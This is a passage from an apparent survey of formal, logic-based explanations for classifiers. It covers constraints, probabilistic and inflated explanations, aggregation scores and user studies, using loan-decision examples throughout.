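Constraints tend to make contrastive explanations longer. Without constraints, income alone is a contrastive explanation for a loan-tree applicant with a verified income, a guarantor and no loan, because the tree refuses anyone with an unverified income. But an applicant with a guarantor can't have an unverified income, so under this constraint the explanation becomes "income, guarantor". The longer explanation is more useful because it describes a change that could happen. On the income data, constraints increased the average size of the smallest contrastive explanation for boosted trees from 1.1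 to 2.1 features.

The constraints also affect how often the features chosen by LIME, SHAP and Anchors are sufficient for the prediction. Yu and colleagues checked this on 62 datasets, some of which were versions of the same data. For boosted trees, adding the constraints raised the share of sufficient explanations from 38% to 61% for LIME, from 73% to 94% for SHAP and from 14% to 73% for Anchors. Many of the counterexamples found without the constraints must therefore have violated the extracted rules. For LIME and SHAP, they used every feature that counted toward the prediction, not only the top few, so some of the sufficient sets were very long.

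#### What the constraints cost

The guarantee now depends on the constraints being true. If an applicant with an unverified income does get a guarantor, the explanation "guarantor" implies approval, but the tree refuses the loan.

Rules extracted from data make this risk hard to judge. The program found about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on average they held for about 99% of the test data. If each rule fails for 1% of new inputs, a new input breaks 20 of them on average. Most of these failures won't affect a given explanation, because it relies on only some of the rules. Yu and colleagues therefore also compute which rules an explanation needs, by removing rules one at a time as long as the guarantee still holds. A loan officer can then read these rules and reject any that look like coincidences.

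Adding the rules gives the solver a longer formula, but the effect on computing time depends on the classifier. For boosted trees, computing one abductive explanation took 80 milliseconds without the rules and 82 with them. For binarized networks, the time fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds.

Classifiers with fast direct methods can lose their speed advantage when constraints limit which applicants are possible. In a tree, finding an open route to a leaf of another class is no longer enough. One must also check whether any possible applicant can follow that route, which is NP-complete for arbitrary constraints but takes polynomial time if the constraints are Horn clauses.

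### Explanations that the constraints make redundant

Constraints can also produce explanations that are short and correct but misleading. The linear loan classifier approves anyone who has at least two of a clean payment record, a permanent job and savings. Suppose people without savings may apply only if they have both a clean payment record and a permanent job. Then "no savings" is an abductive explanation for an approval, because every possible applicant without savings gets the loan. Yu and colleagues give an abstract version of this example.

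Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and propose discarding them by comparing coverage. Here, "clean payment record" also guarantees approval by itself. It covers every possible applicant without savings and many others, so their method discards "no savings".

The number of redundant explanations can be enormous. Suppose an applicant's overall result is "pass" exactly when they pass at least eleven of twenty tests, and a classifier uses only this overall result. If the twenty test results are also features, an applicant who passed every test has 167,961 abductive explanations, namely the overall result and every possible set of eleven tests. When these explanations are compared by coverage, only the overall result remains.

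Gorji and Rubin saw a milder version of this growth with a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. One board had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once they ruled out squares with both an X and an O, and 46 once they added the rules about whose turn it is.

Removing redundant explanations takes a lot of computation. Cooper and Amgoud proved that checking whether another explanation has strictly greater coverage is, in general, hard even if each call to a solver is instant. They also define a version that looks only at a sample of inputs and takes polynomial time. But like other sample-based methods, it can give contradictory explanations for different classes.

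### Accepting a precision below 100%

The remaining remedy is to let an explanation fail for some inputs. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set of features that reaches a chosen precision $\tau$ and contains no smaller set that does:

$$\Pr_{\mathbf{x}}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \;\big|\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big] \geq \tau$$

For the linear loan classifier with all sixteen applicants equally likely, $\{a, b\}$ (clean payment record, permanent job) has a precision of 100% and $\{a\}$ has 75%. So an explanation needs two features if $\tau$ is 95%, but only one if $\tau$ is 75%.

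The reduction in length can be much larger. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a classifier with 1,000 yes/no features. A "yes" on the first feature is worth 1,000 points, a "yes" on any other is worth one, and a positive classification requires at least 1,250 points. If every answer is "yes", a full guarantee needs 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if the other 999 answers are "yes" half the time, about 500 will be "yes", so the first feature alone has a precision of more than 99.9999%.

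In this example, the other 250 features protect only against inputs that will practically never occur. This case is extreme, but the researchers also proved that a small change in $\tau$ can greatly change the length of the explanation.

### Why removing one feature at a time can fail

Below 100%, as noted earlier, fixing another feature can lower the precision. This causes two problems for the simple recipe.

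First, one pass through the features may not be enough. Suppose $\tau$ is 75% for the approved applicant of the loan tree, and the recipe tests freeing the guarantor first. That leaves "income verified, loan", which has a precision of only 50%, so the recipe fixes the guarantor again. It then frees the loan and keeps the income, ending with "income verified, guarantor". But with the loan free, the guarantor could be freed too, because "income verified" alone has a precision of exactly 75%.

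More passes solve that problem but not the second one, which *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* illustrates with a tree for a function of three features. As an invented rule, suppose a computer handles an application unless exactly two of three documents are present, in which case it goes to a human. To explain why the computer handles an application with all three documents:

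| Documents fixed as present | Precision |
|---|---|
| all three | 100% |
| any two | 50% |
| any one | 50% |
| none | 62.5% |

If $\tau$ is 60%, removing any one document from the full set lowers the precision to 50%, so the recipe stops with three features. But the empty set also meets the target, and finding it requires removing all three at once.

A set of features is locally minimal if removing any one of them takes the set below the target. The recipe can find such a set, but confirming that no smaller set within it meets the target may require checking exponentially many subsets.

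### Hard for trees, easier for linear classifiers

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* shows how hard it is even to approximate the size of a smallest probabilistic explanation for a tree. For any small $\varepsilon$, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases for a tree with $n$ features, under a standard assumption about SAT:

- Some set of at most $n^\varepsilon$ features has a precision of at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
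- Every set with fewer than $n - n^\varepsilon$ features has a precision below $\varepsilon$.

For example, when $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, ten features are enough for a precision of 75% in one case, but in the other, reaching even 25% takes at least 9,990 features.

The proof starts from a tree for which it is hard to tell whether fixing some features at "yes" can make approval likely. It then changes the tree to also approve anyone who has every document on a very long list. Each document left free halves the chance of having them all, so the list makes approval likely only if the explanation fixes nearly every document on it. A short explanation must therefore come from the original tree, and telling whether one exists is the hard problem.

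The 2025 journal version of *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* includes inapproximability results of this kind. The 2022 version also identifies trees without this difficulty. In a monotonic tree, if a set of features contains a smaller set that meets the target, you can always remove some single feature and still meet the target, so repeated passes of the recipe work. A smallest explanation is also fast to find if every branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree.

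For linear classifiers, Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that if every answer is "yes" half the time, the features with the largest drops are still the best ones to fix. But computing the precision exactly is difficult, so they let the target vary slightly, assuming that a customer doesn't care whether an explanation holds for 95% or 94.9997% of applicants.

The algorithm first picks a random target within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $\tau$, for example between 94% and 96%. It then sorts the features and uses binary search to find how many it must fix to reach that target, estimating the precision at each step from random inputs. A sample can't reliably distinguish 94.9999% from 95%, but a random target is unlikely to be that close to the precision of any set the search tests. With probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the result is a smallest explanation for the chosen target.

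The running time is polynomial, roughly proportional to $n/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$ for $n$ features. But with 1,000 features, a tolerance of one percentage point and a 10% chance of failure, the proof still requires about 260 million samples for each of about ten steps.

### How much shorter the explanations get

For trees and decision graphs, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* measured how the average size of a smallest explanation changes with the target:

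| Classifier and dataset | 100% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, spam | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Tree, chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Tree, income | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Tree, letter recognition | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Graph, lending | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Graph, tic-tac-toe | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Accepting some errors can make a formal explanation much shorter or barely change its length. For spam, half the features serve only to rule out the last few percent of inputs. For letter recognition and lending, accepting errors on up to 10% of matching inputs shortens the explanation by less than one feature.

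Removing features one at a time can, in theory, stop at a set that still contains a smaller set meeting the target, but this rarely happened. On every dataset, at least 94% of the locally minimal sets contained no such smaller set. On average, they were at most 0.2 features longer than the smallest explanations. For trees, they took at most 0.01 seconds to compute, while the smallest explanations took up to 18 seconds.

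For naive Bayes classifiers, the researchers shortened only the explanations that exceeded a chosen length. With a limit of seven features and a target of 95%, the average length for mushrooms fell from 10.7 to 5.1 features. For chess endgames, it fell from 12.1 to 5.9 at a target of 98%, but 36% of the explanations still had more than seven features, and lowering the target to 90% didn't change that share.

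Izza and colleagues later extended the method to random forests and binarized neural networks. Counting the matching inputs exactly is too slow for these models, so they estimated the precision with an approximate model counter or by sampling. For the networks, the explanations were one-third to two-thirds shorter than abductive explanations.

The tree experiments also measured the true precision of Anchors' rules, the test that suits Anchors best. With a target of 95% and uniformly sampled data, the rules' average precision exceeded 95% on only one of the seven datasets, chess endgames. There they averaged 3.6 features and 97.3% precision, about as good as the formal result. For spam, they averaged 28 features and 65% precision, and took almost 14 minutes on average to compute. The researchers note that the software can generate samples outside the intended distribution, which may account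 for part of the gap. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors' rules also have no length limit.

### The background distribution returns

A precision of 100% means the same thing under any distribution that gives every input some chance of occurring, but any lower figure depends on how likely each input is. The experiments above treat all inputs as equally likely, although in reality some kinds of applicant are more common than others. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* makes the distribution an explicit part of the definition.

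The linear loan classifier shows how much this matters. In the background used earlier to compare SHAP rankings, most applicants have a clean payment record but few have savings:

| Explanation | All inputs equally likely | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| clean payment record | 75% | 68% |
| savings | 75% | 96% |
| clean payment record, permanent job | 100% | 100% |

The classifier and the applicant are the same in both columns, but at a target of 95%, the smallest explanation has two features in one column and one in the other. The rule of fixing the largest drops first also fails in the second column, where savings has a smaller drop than the payment record but fixing savings gives a much higher precision.

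Probabilistic explanations share a weakness with LIME, SHAP and Anchors, because they all depend on a distribution that someone has to choose. Probabilistic explanations can still be more reliable than sampled rules, since for trees and decision graphs one can compute the precision exactly for uniform inputs, without sampling error. But the precision describes a population, so an applicant can't tell from it whether they are among the exceptions.

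Explanations of different decisions can again contradict each other. If all sixteen applicants are equally likely, "clean payment record" explains an approval with 75% precision, and "no permanent job" explains a refusal with the same precision. An applicant with a clean record and no permanent job matches both explanations.

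## When a formal explanation is too narrow

A short explanation may still be of little use to anyone but the person who receives it. The explanation "income of $41,350, debt of $2,800" needs only two features to guarantee a loan, but hardly any other applicant has exactly these values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) call such explanations narrow in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*. They argue that a doctor learns more from "height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m" than from "height 1.825 m".

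Critics raise two other complaints that are easy to confuse with this one. An instance can have thousands of explanations, and the user may see only one, which depends on the order in which a program happened to free the features. An explanation also lists features without showing how important each one is. These complaints need different remedies. Widening a value into a range, for example, doesn't help a user choose among thousands of explanations.

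### How many inputs an explanation covers

Coverage, the share of the feature space that matches an explanation's conditions, measures how narrow the explanation is. For the linear loan classifier, $\{a, b\}$ (clean payment record, permanent job) matches 4 of the 16 possible applicants, or 25%. Each additional yes/no feature halves the coverage, so an explanation with nine yes/no features covers one input in 512.

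An explanation is far narrower when it fixes features to exact numbers. If income can be any whole number of dollars up to 100,000 and debt any up to 25,000, the explanation above covers about one in 2.5 billion combinations of income and debt, even though it uses only two features.

### Widening values into ranges

Izza and colleagues replace each value $v_i$ in an abductive explanation $X$ with a set of values $E_i$ that contains it, such that the guarantee still holds:

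$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i \in E_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

They call the result an inflated explanation if no $E_i$ can grow any further. Suppose a lender uses this tree, with the same limits on income and debt as before:

- If income is below $20,000, refuse.
- If income is at least $20,000 but below $40,000, approve only if debt is below $5,000.
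- If income is $40,000 or more, approve only if debt is below $15,000.

The applicant with an income of $41,350 and a debt of $2,800 gets the loan, and the only abductive explanation contains both features. Widening income first works as follows:

1. The tree can't distinguish between values that lie between the same two thresholds. The explanation can therefore grow at once to "income at least $40,000, debt below $5,000".
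2. Lower the income limit to $20,000. The tree still approves everyone who matches, so keep the new limit.
3. Remove the income limit. The tree refuses anyone who earns less than $20,000, so restore it.
4. Raise the debt limit to $15,000. The tree refuses someone with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $10,000, so restore the limit of $5,000.

The result, "income at least $20,000, debt below $5,000", covers 80% × 20% = 16% of the feature space. Widening debt first gives "income at least $40,000, debt below $15,000", which covers 60% × 60% = 36%. Neither can be widened further, but the second covers more than twice as much. In this small tree, the applicant's path gives the larger ranges directly, but a forest has no single path that would provide them.

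For a feature without an order, such as the color of a car, the algorithm tries adding each of the other values in turn. For a numerical feature in a model without thresholds, it moves the limit in small steps. Izza and colleagues show this with the grade classifier described earlier, where the final score is the larger of $0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H$ and $R$, and a score from 7 up to but not including 9 earns a B. For a student with $Q = 5$, $X = 10$, $H = 5$ and $R = 8$, the explanation is "$Q$ is 5, $R$ is 8". With steps of 0.2, this widens to "$Q$ at most 6.6, $R$ from 7 to 8.8". The true upper limits are just below 6.67 for $Q$ and 9 for $R$. Smaller steps would get closer to them but need more checks.

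Contrastive explanations benefit too. For the applicant above, "income" alone is a contrastive explanation, but it doesn't specify which incomes would lead to a refusal. Here the algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with all values and removing unneeded ones until it reaches "income below $20,000".

Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests with 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. Finding and widening an explanation took 7 seconds on average, and at most about two and a half minutes on any dataset. On half of the datasets, widening added about 100 or more intervals per explanation. These are the small intervals between the forest's thresholds, so their number doesn't show how much of the feature space an explanation covers.

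Widening added nothing on three datasets because all their features are yes/no questions, and letting a yes/no feature take both values is the same as leaving it free. For the same reason, the method can't widen any explanation of the linear loan classifier.

### Finding the most general ranges

To avoid depending on the order, one can search for the ranges with the largest coverage of all. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, do this with an algorithm that starts from the whole feature space and shrinks it. For the applicant above, it could run like this:

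| Proposed ranges | Coverage | Refused applicant inside them | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | income $10,000, debt $2,000 | income at least $20,000 |
| income at least $20,000 | 80% | income $50,000, debt $20,000 | debt below $15,000 |
| income at least $20,000, debt below $15,000 | 48% | income $30,000, debt $10,000 | income at least $40,000 or debt below $5,000 |
| income at least $40,000, debt below $15,000 | 36% | none | – |

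Each proposal is the largest one that excludes all the refused applicants found so far. If a proposal contains no refused applicants at all, no larger correct one exists.

Izza and colleagues compared these most general explanations with ordinary widened ones on 12 datasets with numerical features, using 25 instances of each for the forests. The average coverage on five of them was:

| Dataset | Forest, widened | Forest, most general | Boosted trees, widened | Boosted trees, most general |
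|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 2.6% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 17.8% |
| Appendicitis | 5.3% | 18.4% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| Liver disorders | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Banknotes | 11.8% | 24.1% | 18.2% | 21.3% |
| Iris flowers | 9.7% | 9.9% | 20.6% | 22.3% |

For forests, the search at least doubled the coverage on six of the 12 datasets. For single instances, the coverage sometimes increased several thousandfold, which shows that an unlucky order can leave an explanation much narrower than it needs to be. But the search is slower. An ordinary widened explanation of a forest took less than a second on average, while the most general one took up to 196 seconds, depending on the dataset. In the worst case, the number of proposals grows exponentially with the number of features and thresholds.

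These percentages assume that all values are equally likely. Izza and colleagues can instead weight each range by the share of training data in it. But they still multiply the shares of different features, which ignores any dependence between income and debt.

#### When one feature uses up the slack

In linear classifiers and neural networks, widening one feature's range first can make it impossible to widen the others. The lender from the previous section rates applicants from 0 to 10 on five features and approves totals above 25. With whole-number ratings, an applicant with five 6s has a total of 30 and can lose four points and still be approved. If all four points are used to widen the first rating's range, the explanation becomes "first rating at least 2, the others at least 6".

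*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) proposes Twostep, which first widens each feature's range by only a fraction of the amount available, then goes through the features again and uses up what remains. Twostep uses a solver to find each limit directly, as the nearest value at which the class could change, so it doesn't have to widen the ranges in small steps.

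With a fraction of one half, rounded down, the first rating initially gets two of the four points and the second rating gets one. The last point goes to the first rating on the second pass. The lower limits compare as follows:

| Method | Lower limits | Matching combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One feature takes everything | 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5,625 |
| Twostep | 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 6,000 |
| Best possible | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 6,480 |

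Twostep thus usually improves coverage but does not maximize it. In tests on linear classifiers, the average explanation for banknotes matched 51 of the dataset's 1,372 notes, up from 36 when each feature's range was widened as far as possible in turn. The largest relative gain, 73%, was for a neural network that classifies types of glass, where the average rose from 1.5 matching samples to 2.5. On one dataset, coverage for the linear classifier fell slightly.

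Balancing the ranges helped little on datasets with many features. On each of the five datasets with 13 or more features, an explanation matched at most 2.2 instances on average, including the one it explained. On radar data with 34 features, the average was 1.02 instances.

A formal explanation can be too narrow partly because separate ranges for each feature form a box, while a linear classifier's boundary is slanted. Separate ranges can't express that a low rating on one feature is acceptable if another is high. The lender with the five ratings approves nearly half of the 161,051 possible combinations, but the best box around the applicant with five 6s contains only 4% of all combinations.

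### Choosing among many explanations

Under the linear loan classifier, the approved applicant has three explanations, $\{a, b\}$, $\{a, c\}$ and $\{b, c\}$. Someone who sees only $\{a, b\}$ might conclude that savings don't matter, but all three explanations give the whole rule, since together they match all 8 applicants whom the classifier approves.

Listing every explanation works less well when there are many, as with the naive Bayes classifiers discussed earlier, which had more than 29,000 per instance on average. Even a complete list may not describe the whole classifier, because it covers only inputs that resemble the instance. For example, an applicant with a clean record and a permanent job but no savings has just one explanation, $\{a, b\}$, which matches half of the approved applicants.

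A long list can be summarized by reporting only the features that occur in every explanation. These are quick to find, but there may be none, as in the loan case. For a decision tree, the contrastive explanations are a better summary. The tree with $2^{200}$ abductive explanations has only 201 contrastive ones, which determine all the abductive ones.

#### Letting someone's preferences decide

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Audemard and colleagues to choose an explanation by preference. A simple version needs only the recipe that frees one feature at a time. If an applicant would rather not rely on a permanent job, the program tries to free that feature first and ends with the explanation "no missed payment, savings". This takes a single pass but doesn't guarantee the best explanation by every measure of preference.

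It also matters whose preferences decide which explanation is given. The lender in the earlier example accepts employed applicants if they are male or own property. An employed man who owns property therefore has two explanations, "employed, male" and "employed, owner". If the lender chooses, it can always give such applicants the second one, which is correct but doesn't mention gender.

#### Selecting by coverage

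A more neutral rule is to choose the explanation that applies to the most people. Cooper and Amgoud discard an explanation only if another one covers all the same inputs and at least one more. They proved that when there are no constraints between features, their rule never eliminates an abductive explanation, so all three remain in the loan case.

The explanations also each cover 4 of the 16 possible inputs, so coverage doesn't separate them if all applicants are equally likely. In the background where 90% of applicants have a clean record, 60% a permanent job and 20% savings, $\{a, b\}$ covers 54% of applicants, $\{a, c\}$ 18% and $\{b, c\}$ 12%. Choosing an explanation by coverage therefore makes the choice depend on the background, although the guarantee still doesn't.

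CRIL's *Coverage Reasons*, a page in the documentation of the explanation tool PyXAI, describes how to use the tool to compute an explanation with maximal coverage under known constraints. According to the page, the result may contain more conditions than an ordinary explanation. For example, if every applicant with a guarantor has a verified income, "guarantor" and "guarantor, income verified" cover the same people, so coverage alone gives no reason to prefer the shorter one.

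Cooper and Amgoud's sample-based version also works for classifiers whose internals are inaccessible, but its guarantee holds only for the sample. A single explanation still leaves out the alternatives, whichever rule we use to select it.

### Scores that count explanations

Biradar and colleagues use a loan example to show what a single explanation leaves out. The applicant is 30, wants a loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has $60,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone over 20 who borrows for education, anyone with a credit score above 700 and anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. If the applicant sees only "age, purpose", they can't tell whether their credit score played any role, although it would have been enough for approval by itself.

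The proposed remedy combines all the abductive explanations into one score per feature. The simplest score is the share of explanations that contain the feature, so an irrelevant feature always gets 0. In the linear loan case, the payment record, the job and the savings each get 2/3, and the age of the account gets 0.

For the education loan, the share is 1/3 for each of the four features, even though age needs the purpose beside it and the credit score needs nothing. Biradar and colleagues therefore compare three scores, two of them named after measures of voting power:

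- **Holler-Packel:** the number of explanations that contain the feature. Dividing by the total number of explanations gives the share.
- **Deegan-Packel:** the same count, but an explanation with $k$ features contributes only $1/k$.
- **Responsibility:** $1/k$ for the shortest explanation that contains the feature, ignoring all the others.

The last two both give 1 to the credit score and the bank balance, and 1/2 to age and purpose. But they can disagree, as they do for the earlier linear classifier whose five features have drops of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, where the drops of the fixed features must total more than 4. It has five explanations: the first feature alone, the second with any one of the last three, and the last three together. The final column of the table gives the corrected SHAP scores based on sufficiency.

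| Feature | Share | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Corrected SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drop of 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| drop of 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| each drop of 2 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The share has the weakness noted earlier and ranks the first feature last. Deegan-Packel still ranks it below the second feature, because three explanations with two features each outweigh one with a single feature. Responsibility and the corrected SHAP scores rank it first.

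#### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues proved that each score is the only one with a certain set of properties. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel share three of these. Renaming the features doesn't change the scores, a feature in no explanation gets 0, and a feature's score doesn't fall if it keeps all its explanations and gains new ones. The two differ only in their required totals. Holler-Packel scores must add up to the combined length of all explanations, and Deegan-Packel scores must add up to the number of explanations.

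A loan applicant seems to have no good reason to care about either total. As with SHAP, the proof shows which score follows from a set of requirements but gives little reason to prefer one set to another. The useful properties are those the two scores share, especially that irrelevant features score zero. Biradar and colleagues also found that their scores withstand the attacks that fool LIME and SHAP and can reveal biases that those methods miss.

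#### What the scores cost and what they lose

Computing these scores directly requires all the explanations, and there can be exponentially many. A program can stop early and count only those it has found, but then the scores depend on which explanations it finds first. Izza and colleagues point out another drawback in their work on probabilistic explanations. The features with a nonzero share are together sufficient for the prediction, but in practice there are many more of them than in a single abductive explanation, which again makes the result harder to read.

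The scores also don't show which features work together. Suppose one lender approves anyone with both a clean record and a permanent job, or both savings and an old account. Another approves anyone with at least two of the four. For an applicant who has all four, every feature has a share of 1/2 and a responsibility of 1/2 with either lender. But a clean record and savings together guarantee the loan only from the second lender. Someone who needs to know which combinations are enough still has to look at the individual explanations.

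### From single explanations to rules for the whole classifier

Explanations of different instances can be combined into rules for the whole classifier. For the loan tree, the explanations "income verified, guarantor" and "income verified, no loan" together give the approval formula shown earlier.

In principle, one can build a complete set of rules for any classifier by repeatedly explaining an input that no rule covers yet, until none are left. Each rule is correct on its own, so stopping early still gives an accurate, though incomplete, set. But a complete set can be far too long. If a lender requires at least eleven "yes" answers out of twenty, an applicant who gives exactly eleven matches only the rule that lists those eleven answers, so the set needs a rule for each of the 167,960 possible combinations.

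Recent work keeps the number of rules small by giving up the guarantee. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, study a type of linear classifier for graphs, called simple graph convolution. It can, for instance, assign a topic to a scientific paper based on the words in that paper and in papers a few citations away. Their method has three steps:

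1. Compute an abductive explanation for each paper. It consists of pairs such as "the word *neuron* in this neighboring paper". Because the scores are linear, each check only requires a few sums.
2. Replace the identity of the neighbor with its distance, as in "the word *neuron* occurs in the explanation, one citation away". Papers with different neighbors can now share conditions.
3. For each topic, train a small decision tree that uses these conditions to predict the classifier's output, and turn its paths into rules.

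The rules agreed with the classifier up to 30.2% more often than those from LogicXGNN, another method for extracting rules from graph classifiers, and there were up to 83.8% fewer rules. These figures are the best results across the datasets, not averages.

The explanations in the first step have a weaker guarantee than usual. They include only words that are present, so the predicted topic is certain to stay the same if other words disappear, but not if new ones appear. The final rules have no guarantee, since a tree learned them from examples. They also can't replace the classifier, because their conditions refer to words in a paper's explanation, and computing that explanation requires running the classifier. The agreement figures therefore don't show how well a person could predict the topic from the words alone.

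### Guaranteeing the confidence as well as the class

Wide coverage also has a drawback, because the same explanation can apply to both clear and borderline cases. Chagas and colleagues measure this by the model's lowest confidence in its prediction across the inputs the explanation covers. For boosted trees, they convert the total score $S$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other, into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-S})$ in the positive class.

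Applied to the number of points above the threshold of 4.5, the same formula gives the linear loan classifier's approved applicant a confidence of 99.3%. Their explanations guarantee less:

| Features fixed | Lowest score | Lowest confidence | Applicants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b, c$ | 5 | 62% | 4 |
| $a, c$ | 6 | 82% | 4 |
| $a, b$ | 7 | 92% | 4 |
| $a, b, c$ | 9 | 98.9% | 2 |
| $a, b, c, d$ | 9.4 | 99.3% | 1 |

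The first three rows are equally good explanations of the class, but they guarantee very different levels of confidence. A user who asks for at least 90% confidence gets $\{a, b\}$, while one who asks for 99% gets all four features, including the age of the account, which is irrelevant to the class.

To find such explanations, Chagas and colleagues free one feature at a time as before, but keep a feature fixed if freeing it could push the confidence below the chosen minimum. In their experiments, ordinary abductive explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in its prediction for the explained instance. Raising the minimum made the explanations only modestly longer.

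Each added condition reduces coverage, so this remedy makes the explanation even narrower. It also relies on the model's confidence estimates. If the model is overconfident, an explanation can guarantee 99% confidence in repayment for applicants who often fail to repay.

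## What people do with each kind of explanation

Shortening or widening an explanation is an improvement only if it helps readers. Few or no experiments appear to have given people abductive explanations and measured how they used them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of written rules, including Anchors' rules, which look like abductive explanations but have a weaker guarantee.

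Asking people what they think of an explanation doesn't show whether they can use it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, reports a survey in which 12 people read two program-generated explanations, and 75% said of each that it made sense at first reading. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people rate explanations and then use them, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers.

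### Predicting what the classifier will do

In their paper on Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two, from either LIME or Anchors. At each stage, they predicted the classifier's output for ten new cases. They were supposed to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and could otherwise choose "I don't know."

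The paper reports how often the students answered and how often their answers were right. Multiplying the two gives the approximate share of all cases that they got right or wrong:

| Explanations seen | Income: right | Income: wrong | Reoffending: right | Reoffending: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| one from LIME | 61% | 28% | 54% | 1% |
| one from Anchors | 43% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
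| two from LIME | 71% | 8% | 46% | 17% |
| two from Anchors | 54% | 8% | 43% | 2% |

Students with Anchors' rules were rarely wrong. They took 10 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 24 to 38 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred the rules. But LIME led to more right answers in all four comparisons, because students who used it answered more often. Because a rule shows when it applies, people know when to abstain. They apply LIME's coefficients, which lack this information, more widely and sometimes wrongly.

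An abductive explanation should have a similar effect, since it is also a rule. If someone knows that the linear loan classifier approves every applicant with no missed payment and a permanent job, they can be sure about 4 of the 16 possible applicants, but have to guess or abstain for the other 12.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and didn't let them abstain. They collected 2,166 answers. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so the students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer.

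On income data, accuracy without explanations was about 71%. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) and Anchors by 5 (−4 to 14). Only LIME's gain was statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that LIME may not be better than Anchors. The experiment had only about four tests for each combination of method and data. With ten combinations, at least one result as strong as LIME's would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if no method helped.

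Neither method clearly helped with movie reviews. For one review, Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason for a positive prediction. The students then had to predict the output after "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help them. An abductive explanation would have the same limitation, however strong its guarantee.

The small gains in such experiments need to be compared with a careful baseline. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people who saw random attributions answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, when about 50% would be expected from uninformative explanations. A plain linear model, the simplest method tested, did best.

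The choice of cases to explain may also matter. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations less well for cases near the decision boundary. People got better at predicting the model's output after seeing explanations of misclassified cases and of altered cases with a different outcome, especially with LIME.

### Long lists and the limit of seven

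The seven-feature limit that papers on formal explanations use comes from a 1956 paper by George Miller. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarizes Miller's argument as being that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. An item can be a group of smaller ones, so the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

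This limit applies to what people can keep in mind, and they don't have to keep a written list in mind. A loan officer can check twelve conditions one at a time and look back at any of them. The limit matters more if someone hears the explanation over the phone or has to apply it later from memory. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

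Research on formal explanations mostly assumes that shorter explanations are more useful. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) calls it a typical assumption that smaller sufficient sets are more useful, and *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls this a widely held belief.

Lage and colleagues directly tested the effect of the length of the rules. They invented rules for recommending food or medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines and stayed on the screen. Participants used them to work out a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

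Each additional line added about one second to response time, so ten lines took roughly nine seconds longer than two. Length had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found strong effects on time and satisfaction but much weaker effects on accuracy, which tended to fall slightly as the rules got longer.

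These results don't show that everyone can cope with long rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people across six experiments but analyzed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have made up for harder rules by taking more time. Ten lines are also far fewer than the hundreds of pixels in some formal explanations of images.

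Each new concept slowed participants by about six seconds, more than an extra line did. They also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled out its conditions. Shortening an explanation by replacing three conditions with an unfamiliar term such as "stable applicant" may therefore make it slower to use.

#### Removing and grouping details

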